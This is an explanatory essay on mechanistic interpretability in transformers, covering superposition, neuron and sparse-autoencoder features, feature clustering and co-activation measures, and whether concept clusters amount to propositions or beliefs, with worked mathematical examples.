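# Neuron Clusters and Conceptual Resonance in Transformers, and Whether They Encode Beliefs

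## Activations, concepts, propositions and beliefs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Almost all are transformers, a type of artificial neural network. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a transformer until its predictions are good. Because nobody writes out the rules it follows, researchers have to work out afterwards what the finished network does. The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this by studying the network's internal parts. Researchers have found parts that respond to recognisable concepts, such as a city or a famous person, and they can sort these into clusters whose members are active together or resemble each other in some other measurable way.

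Suppose a cluster of this kind becomes active whenever a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and Paris. This would not by itself show that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because the cluster may register only that the text is about Paris and its landmarks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that the difference matters in practice. The concept of an earthquake could be active both in a system that believes an earthquake has happened and in a very different system that has an earthquake as its goal.

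### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a stack of layers then refines this initially generic vector using the surrounding text. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it". Each layer also has a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

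Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector at layer $l+1$ is the old vector plus two contributions:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l$$

The formula comes from *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026). Its running vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The model computes its prediction from the final sum.

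A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP block. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) applies "neuron" to every output coordinate of every linear step in a network, while *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves it for coordinates that the architecture makes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The narrower usage is better for transformers. Without such a function, an engineer can mix the coordinates and undo the mixing in the next set of weights, which changes the coordinates but not the model's output. So there is no particular reason to expect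 a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, though an MLP neuron might.

Weights are the numbers that training sets. They are stored with the model and stay the same from one text to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer and word position while it processes a particular text, so they change with the text.

### Why one neuron answers to several things

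Individual neurons seldom correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model with 512 MLP neurons that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being written in French) than it has dimensions. It can do this if each feature has its own direction in activation space, where each neuron is an axis, and the directions overlap slightly.

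Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Two neurons represent three features, with red as the direction (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120° apart. The first neuron varies with all three colours, so nobody could label it "the red neuron", but projecting the two-neuron vector onto each colour's direction still recovers the colours. Pure red of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 for red and −1/2 for green and blue, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovery is exact whenever only one feature is active.

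The readings become less accurate when features occur together. Red and green at full strength produce readings of 1/2 each. Red at full strength with green at half strength produces a green reading of zero, even though green is present. If all three colours are equally strong, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is also the vector for no colour, so no method of reading can distinguish the two cases. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. For example, most texts do not contain both Korean and an HTTP request.

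Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off in small networks trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions. When all five were equally important and each was present 5 per cent of the time, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

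Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles in a two-neuron space. If the pair is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron that can only be on or off. The network must predict the next token in four equally likely situations, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the network is certain there and guesses among three answers elsewhere, for an average error (cross-entropy loss) of about 0.8. If the neuron is on in two situations, the network always guesses between two answers, and the error falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though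 there is no superposition. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

The label on a single neuron is a poor guide to what the model represents. Researchers have largely moved to studying directions in activation space, which may involve many neurons, and to using sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

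### What "conceptual resonance" can mean

"Conceptual resonance" is an informal phrase with no settled technical definition. It is a natural description of what happens when a text about December also activates units for Christmas. Researchers can measure how often the features of related concepts are active on the same texts, and how close together the directions of those features lie.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how this closeness can arise. They turned passages of Wikipedia text into checklists of which of 10,000 frequent words occurred, and trained a small network to compress and rebuild each checklist. Overlap often helped the network, unlike in the colour example, where it was a nuisance. Since "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, the presence of one is a reason to raise the reading for the other. When the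 network had to compress the checklists strongly, to 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clustering weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the training penalised large weights.

This was a small network and not a language model, but it matters for the question of belief because it formed neat clusters of related concepts from checklists that ignore word order. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in the Eiffel Tower" produce the same checklist, so the network could not represent the difference between them. In a full language model, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported some preliminary evidence that several features jointly represent a broad topic.

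In neuroscience, "resonance" has a stricter meaning. In Stephen Grossberg's theory of the brain, set out in *The resonant brain*, two groups of cells resonate when they excite each other in a loop that synchronises, amplifies and prolongs their activity. Two features being active together in a transformer does not imply such a loop, because later layers send nothing back to earlier ones during a single pass.

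### Topic, proposition and attitude

Three questions about a cluster need separate answers: what it is about, which claim (if any) it represents, and what stance the model takes toward that claim.

A topic, such as Paris, the Eiffel Tower or landmarks, is what a text is about, and one can name it without saying anything true or false. A proposition is a content that can be true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. On one standard view, which Chalmers uses, propositions are built out of concepts, but the concepts alone do not determine the proposition. In his example, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

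Like negation, the arrangement of concepts changes what a sentence claims. Millière and Buckner use the pair "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry", which contain the same three words but make different claims. To represent either claim, a model must record who loves whom, and no list of active concepts includes that information. Representing which concept fills which role is usually called binding.

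An attitude is a stance toward a proposition. A person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, suppose it for the sake of argument, or attribute the thought to a neighbour, and the proposition is the same each time. In studying language models, it is easy to confuse the model's attitudes with those of the writers whose text it processes. A model can represent that a writer asserts something without accepting it, just as a reader can follow a liar's story. A cluster that distinguishes assertions from questions may therefore track the writer's stance without showing what the model's stance is.

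Some philosophers doubt that "belief" is the right word for any state of a program. Chalmers proposes a broader category, generalized propositional attitudes, under which even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Using this category, researchers can study the three questions without first settling the dispute about minds.

Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, which in practice means that it reliably occurs when the thing is present, and the system must use that information in what it does next. Even the modest claim that a cluster is about Paris therefore needs evidence for both conditions. Observing that the cluster becomes active on texts about Paris provides evidence only for the first, because the model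 might never use the cluster.

### Judgments in activations, beliefs in weights

Philosophers use "belief" for an ordinary state, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as roughly the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case, whether or not we are thinking about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath and the thought is at the front of her mind. For the rest of the day it is a standing, or dispositional, belief.

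Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes, which he prefers to call judgments when they concern what is true, would lie in the activations, and standing ones in the weights. He describes an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues that changed both in the language model GPT-J. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answered "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for the tower's name, which lost the answer, and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. They then altered weights in a middle layer, a change that persists into later runs, whereas a change to the activations affects only a single run. The altered model answered "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there.

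This division is rough. Weights affect the output only through activations, and activations can carry content that no weight stores, such as an appointment the user just mentioned. Judgment and belief can also differ in people. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but frequently acts as if they were not. He takes the occurrent judgment in such cases to diverge from the dispositional belief. So a cluster of active units is at most evidence of a judgment during that run. To attribute a standing belief, a researcher needs to know whether the same state recurs across many prompts and how it depends on the weights.

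### Seven test sentences

One small set of sentences is enough to pull the three questions apart.

| Sentence | How it differs from the plain statement |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | This is the plain statement |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris. | The opposite claim |
| Paris is in the Eiffel Tower. | The same concepts with their roles swapped |
| Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris? | The same content, with nothing asserted |
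| In the story, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | The same content, asserted only of a fiction |
| Marie believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | The same content, attributed to someone else |
| La tour Eiffel est à Paris. | The same claim in French |

All seven share a topic. Suppose a cluster is equally active on each of them. Its activity then doesn't indicate whether the text affirms or denies the claim, or which thing is inside which. A later layer that read only that cluster couldn't distinguish these cases either, because it would receive the same numbers each time. The model may well represent these differences somewhere, but so far there is evidence only that the cluster responds to the topic.

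The cluster's steady activity doesn't favour the belief reading, because a cluster for Parisian landmarks would behave the same way. A defender of the belief reading could reasonably argue that the model does believe the tower is in Paris, and that any mention of the two activates this belief, whether in a question, a story or a denial. But a landmark cluster would also be active in all of these cases. To tell the two readings apart, we would need cases where the topic stays fixed and the model's view of the facts changes.

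The phrase "equally active" also needs care, because a single total for the whole cluster can hide differences between its units or between word positions. Those differences might carry the information about roles.

A cluster whose activity differs between these sentences does not necessarily represent a proposition either. The negation contains the word "not", the question ends in a question mark, and only the sentence about Marie contains her name. A unit that responds to any of these features will respond differently to the sentences without representing what they claim. The French translation helps with part of this problem because it changes nearly all the words but keeps the claim. A cluster that is inactive on the translation was probably responding to English wording. There is reason to expect some clusters to stay active, because *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) transferred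 activations between translation prompts and found representations of concepts that do not depend on the language. But the translation test cannot distinguish a cluster for the concept of Paris from one for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, since both would stay active.

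## Finding neurons, directions and sparse features

Before running the seven test sentences, a researcher has to decide what the cluster's members are. The usual choices are single neurons, directions for concepts picked in advance, and sparse features learned by an autoencoder.

### Single neurons

A researcher can label a neuron without training another model. The researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records the neuron's activation at every word position, and reads the passages where it was highest. If they all concern Paris, the label is "Paris". Neurons are attractive to study because they are parts of the model and later computations use their values, whereas a unit that a researcher constructs afterwards may correspond to nothing the model uses.

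Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at their weaker activations, so they divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals and drew examples from all of them. Even the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can differ in meaning. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, took 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had a language model label each group. They found that one neuron in the model GPT-2 XL responded to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things, although earlier researchers had labelled it "possibly monosemantic".

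### Directions for a chosen concept

If the researcher already knows which concept to look for, it is easier to search for it directly. To find a direction for Paris, one collects texts about Paris and comparable texts about other cities, records the activations at the same layer and word position in each, and averages the two sets separately. The direction is the difference between the averages:

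$$d = \mu_{\text{Paris}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

Projecting a new activation onto $d$ gives a score for how Paris-like it is.

Logistic regression starts from the same two sets but fits a classifier. It searches for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$P(\text{Paris} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is close to 1 on the Paris texts and close to 0 on the others. The direction is then $w$.

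Logistic regression and the difference of class averages can give different directions. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first holds the concept's value (+1 or −1) plus some unrelated quantity $n$, and the second holds $n$ alone. If $n$ averages zero in both classes, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference lies entirely along the first coordinate. Logistic regression gives the two coordinates equal and opposite weights, because subtracting $n$ leaves only the concept's value. The regression is therefore better for detecting the concept. The difference of averages shows how the activations move when the concept changes, so it is a natural choice for adding or removing the concept.

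Both methods also pick up any other differences between the two sets. If most of the Paris texts come from travel guides, the direction will partly represent travel guides. The same problem arises when researchers use these methods to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

A concept direction can only reveal a concept that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands or millions of directions at once, without labelled texts. Researchers train it on a large stock of activations from one place in the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard version as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

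$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot (x - c) + b_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector. The numbers $z_i$ together form the code $z$, which is usually much longer than $x$. The encoder vector $w_i$ determines when feature $i$ becomes active, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training also adjusts the constants $b_i$ and $c$. Training minimises the loss

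$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the squared error penalises poor reconstruction and the other term adds up the activations in the code, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained autoencoders on the model Llama-3.1-8B, prevents this by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each batch of training data.

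An autoencoder for the earlier colour example can use the directions for red (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2) as both encoder and decoder vectors, with the constants set to zero. Red at full strength with green at half strength gives the activation (0.75, 0.43). The encoder computes 0.75 for red, 0 for green and −0.75 for blue, and ReLU turns these into the code (0.75, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies red's direction by 0.75 and returns (0.75, 0). The squared error is about 0.19. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.075, for a loss of about 0.26.

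The code (1, 0.5, 0) would have rebuilt the activation exactly, at a loss of only 0.15. The dictionary contained the right directions, but one multiplication followed by ReLU did not produce the right amounts, which a more powerful search would find. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself could not access, since the model's MLP layers are about as simple as the encoder.

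Gao and colleagues used a variant called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(r), \qquad r_i = w_i \cdot (x - c)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the squared error. The standard sparsity penalty shrinks every activation, including those that belong in the code. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity.

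### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In an influential 2023 demonstration of the method, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron corresponded to this feature, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

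To check whether this feature was typical, a member of the team rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. Units scored higher when an explanation fitted both their activations and their effects on the output, and the team regarded units scoring above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

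### A second look at neurons

After such results, most researchers who traced computations through a model used sparse features instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, after a matrix multiplication had mixed the neurons together. The coordinates of that output have no special status, just like those of the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units.

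Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. The researchers scored each neuron by how much its activation changed between the two versions, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the model's preference. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit $C$ and replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, they measured

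$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged out. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full preference. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the circuit, which should destroy the preference. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This matched the sparsity of circuits built from the *Llama Scope* features.

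They then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer. Because the researchers selected the neurons this way, the case shows only that some readable neurons take part in the computation. A full explanation would also have to cover the other 234.

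Neurons can work well here and still be polysemantic. "Sparse" means that few neurons matter for one behaviour, and a neuron that matters for Dallas may still respond to something unrelated in another text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that a single label can fit an ordinary neuron poorly. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used only the description to guess which of 20 new texts made the neuron active. It was right 56.5 per cent of the time for a standard transformer, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 86.6 per cent of the time for a transformer built to keep only its strongest neurons active. Neurons are therefore a reasonable choice for tracing how a model handles a particular prompt, but using them to say what a unit means across all prompts is riskier.

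### What an automatic label describes

Nobody can read the top passages for millions of units, so a language model usually writes the labels. It receives passages with the active words marked and proposes a short description, which is then tested on new text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, a model uses the description to predict the unit's activation on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model uses the description to identify which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit.

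The choice of test passages affects the score. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly, even though it wrongly predicts activity on every other use of the word. A test misses this error if it mostly checks whether the description covers the active passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell considerably when the test used only random passages, although the sparse features still scored higher than the alternatives.

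Kopf and colleagues reversed the procedure by having a language model write ten texts that fitted a label, then measuring how often these activated the unit more than random texts did. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of their five labels scored 0.85 and the average of the five scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. For sparse features in two other models, even the best label scored 0.57 and 0.54. The scoring formula may partly explain the low sparse-feature scores, because it counts ties as failures and a sparse feature is often zero on both texts.

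Even an accurate label of this kind describes only the texts that activate a unit and omits what the unit then contributes to the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active mainly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The label "the word 'the' in mathematics" is correct but omits this effect on the prediction. In the Dallas circuit, one neuron in the group for saying "Austin" was described as "words ending in 'un'", and a neuron that helped produce capitals was labelled as responding to "is" when a text refers to state capitals.

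A researcher can study a unit's effects separately from what triggers it. Bricken and colleagues had a language model read each feature's description and guess which next words the feature would favour. The model was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance was 50 per cent. Descriptions of triggers therefore help predict effects, but many of the predictions are wrong.

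### Features that change with the seed

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which are set by a number called the seed. If the features belonged to the model, different seeds should produce much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximise the pairs' overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. Some features with no counterpart had clear, high-scoring labels, such as abbreviated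 country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a readable label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

Features recur more reliably in small dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2, and matched features between runs by a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

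The unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so a group of features may be more reproducible than its members. Several sets of axes can fit the same region equally well, just as north-east and north-west describe a flat map as well as north and east do. When this happens, the seed can determine which set the autoencoder learns.

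Features with matching directions can also differ in their effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image-processing network and compared the result with removing its closest match from another seed. The two removals changed the output in nearly the same way for between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. Two features can add the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. These percentages may not hold for language models, but it would be worth making the same comparison there before treating two matched features as one.

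### Split and absorbed features

The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, makes concepts harder to count, but each of the narrower features still makes sense.

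Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a feature in the model Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. Another feature, specific to "short", was active in its place. This feature's direction was only slightly aligned with the direction for beginning with S, but it was active about five times as strongly as the general feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing only the part that did not point along the S direction had no significant effect.

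The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept always accompanies another. Suppose the directions for "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular and have length 1, and both concepts are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same sum with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the autoencoder represents the word "short" with one merged feature and leaves the general "begins with S" feature inactive on that word.

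Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Logistic regression outperformed every autoencoder in their main comparison at detecting first letters, which is a good reason to use a concept direction when the concept is known. Absorption could easily happen with landmarks too. A feature for Paris might be inactive on "the Eiffel Tower" because a feature for the tower already includes the direction for Paris. The inactive feature would then be poor evidence that the model had failed to connect the tower with Paris.

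### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every autoencoder leaves some of the activation unexplained, and the usual ways of reporting this can understate how much the missing part affects the model's performance. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. By a common measure, which compares the resulting damage with that of setting the activations to zero, the autoencoder preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. But setting them to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. With the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

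Good reconstruction does not show that the features are the right ones, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder could easily have no separate feature for an idea that seldom appears in the training text.

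### Readable features in random networks

A more basic check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues gave transformers random weights, trained autoencoders on their activations and labelled the features automatically. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those from trained models. This can happen because the words of a text already have a sparse structure, which a random network can preserve, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that is active on one particular word.

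In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they remained tied to one or a few words. A high label score is therefore weak evidence of learning, but a feature that is active on many different expressions of the same idea is stronger evidence.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on real models by fixing parts of the autoencoder at random values, or keeping its directions close to their random starting points. The best of these restricted versions scored close to normal autoencoders on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted edits to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own units, though the result does not prove that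 normal features are meaningless.

### Must every computation have features?

These problems might be faults in current autoencoders that better training would fix. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued that they may instead come from the assumption behind autoencoders. His 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two claims. The weak claim is that models represent some things as directions in activation space, and Smith saw considerable evidence for it. The strong claim is that everything a model computes consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Finding many good examples of such features supports the weak claim but is little evidence for the strong one.

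Smith gives several reasons for doubt. Computer programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter is essential but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a model had a similar feature, a label based on the texts that activate it would be baffling. A larger set of features can also hide structure. A model might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions and combine them as needed, while an oversized autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle".

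His deeper argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may picture the board, but something must still pick the move. If every piece of knowledge needed an explicit representation, and using that representation needed another, the explanation would never end. At some point a mechanism must do the right thing without consulting a representation. Dennett calls the knowledge built into such a mechanism tacit. A network could move knights correctly through many small circuits working together, with no feature for the rule for how knights move.

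The main reply is that sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong claim is false. Smith accepts this. He later wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title for his essay than "could be wrong", but also that people still find autoencoders valuable for exploring and debugging models. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar position from their seed experiments, describing the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Researchers can use a feature to decide what to test next even if another seed would have produced a different one, so this defence is reasonable as long as nobody treats the tool's usefulness as evidence for the strong claim.

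Smith's argument matters most when a search for beliefs finds nothing. A model might reliably answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and draw the right conclusions from it, even if no single unit represents that fact. Failing to find such a unit would not show that the model lacks the belief.

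## Grouping units into clusters and measuring conceptual resonance

Since single features can split or change with the seed, researchers also study groups of them. They can cluster units by comparing their input weights, the texts that activate them, the directions they add to the activations, or their roles in a computation.

### Neurons with similar input weights

Two neurons with nearly the same input weights compute nearly the same weighted sum from any input, so they tend to be active together. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, use this fact to group neurons without recording their activations. They treat each neuron's input weights as a point in space and group the points with balanced k-means clustering. K-means starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its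 points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The balanced version also keeps the groups equal in size.

The equal sizes imitate mixture-of-experts models, whose MLP blocks consist of separate sub-networks, or "experts", only some of which run on a given input. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether an ordinary transformer contains something similar. They used a related method to divide each MLP block they studied in the language model T5 into 16 groups. They then assembled 576 yes-or-no tests: 529 on which of two senses a word had, 39 on whether a factual statement was correct, and 8 from standard language tasks. For each test, they found the 1 per cent of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer. If one group contained far more of these neurons than expected by chance, they called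 it a functional expert.

The table gives the percentage of groups that qualified.

| What the neurons predicted | Random groups, untrained T5 | Random groups, trained T5 | Clusters, trained T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sense of a word | 1.6 | 25.2 | 33.8 |
| Whether a factual statement is correct | 0.1 | 6.1 | 21.4 |
| The answer in a language task | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.0 |

The middle column matters most because it shows that a quarter of the random groups in the trained model qualified for word senses. This happened because the same neurons often do well on many tests, and the statistical test assumes that they don't. Clustering therefore added fairly little for word senses and much more for facts and tasks. The result for facts is also weaker evidence about belief than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues made their false statements by swapping in random names. A neuron could score well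 by detecting pairs of names that seldom occur together.

The table has no column for clusters in an untrained model, so it cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the clustering method. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared the language model Mistral 7B with a copy that had random weights. They grouped the neurons in each layer into 128 clusters by applying balanced k-means to their input weights, then picked out the neurons most specific to each of several kinds of text, such as code, biology and law. These neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters in the trained model than in the random one, which is evidence that the clusters partly reflect what the model learned. The concentration was weaker in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

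Pochinkov and colleagues also found that related kinds of text tended to share neurons, but much of this pattern was already present in the random network. They suggest that training refines a structure that exists from the start. A simpler explanation, as with the readable features of random networks, may be that related texts share words. In either case, a researcher who finds that medical and biology texts use overlapping neurons should check an untrained copy of the model before concluding that the model learned the connection.

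A cluster of neurons can also cut across the categories people would use. Qiu and colleagues tracked which clusters their fine-tuned models used on eight tasks. The models used one cluster heavily on a task about duplicate questions and a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but hardly used it on two other tasks of the same two kinds. They used another cluster heavily on all eight. Requiring clusters to be the same size distorts the grouping further. If every cluster must contain 100 neurons, a natural group of 30 has to include 70 neurons from outside it, and a natural group of 300 has to be split.

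### How often two features are active together

For sparse features, researchers more often run text through the model and count how often features are active together. Suppose that over 10,000 tokens, feature A is active on 200, feature B on 150, and both on 120. Then A is active alone on 80 tokens, B alone on 30, and neither on 9,770. If the two features were independent, they would both be active on only about 200 × 150 / 10,000 = 3 tokens.

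The phi coefficient turns these counts into a correlation:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ counts the tokens where both features are active, $n_{00}$ those where neither is, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ those where only A or only B is. The totals for A and B are $n_A$ and $n_B$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. In the example,

$$\phi = \frac{120 \times 9770 - 80 \times 30}{\sqrt{200 \times 9800 \times 150 \times 9850}} \approx 0.69$$

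Phi is 1 when two features are always active on the same tokens, 0 when they are independent, and negative when they coincide less often than they would by chance. The Jaccard overlap, a simpler measure, is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is, which gives 120 / 230, or about 0.52.

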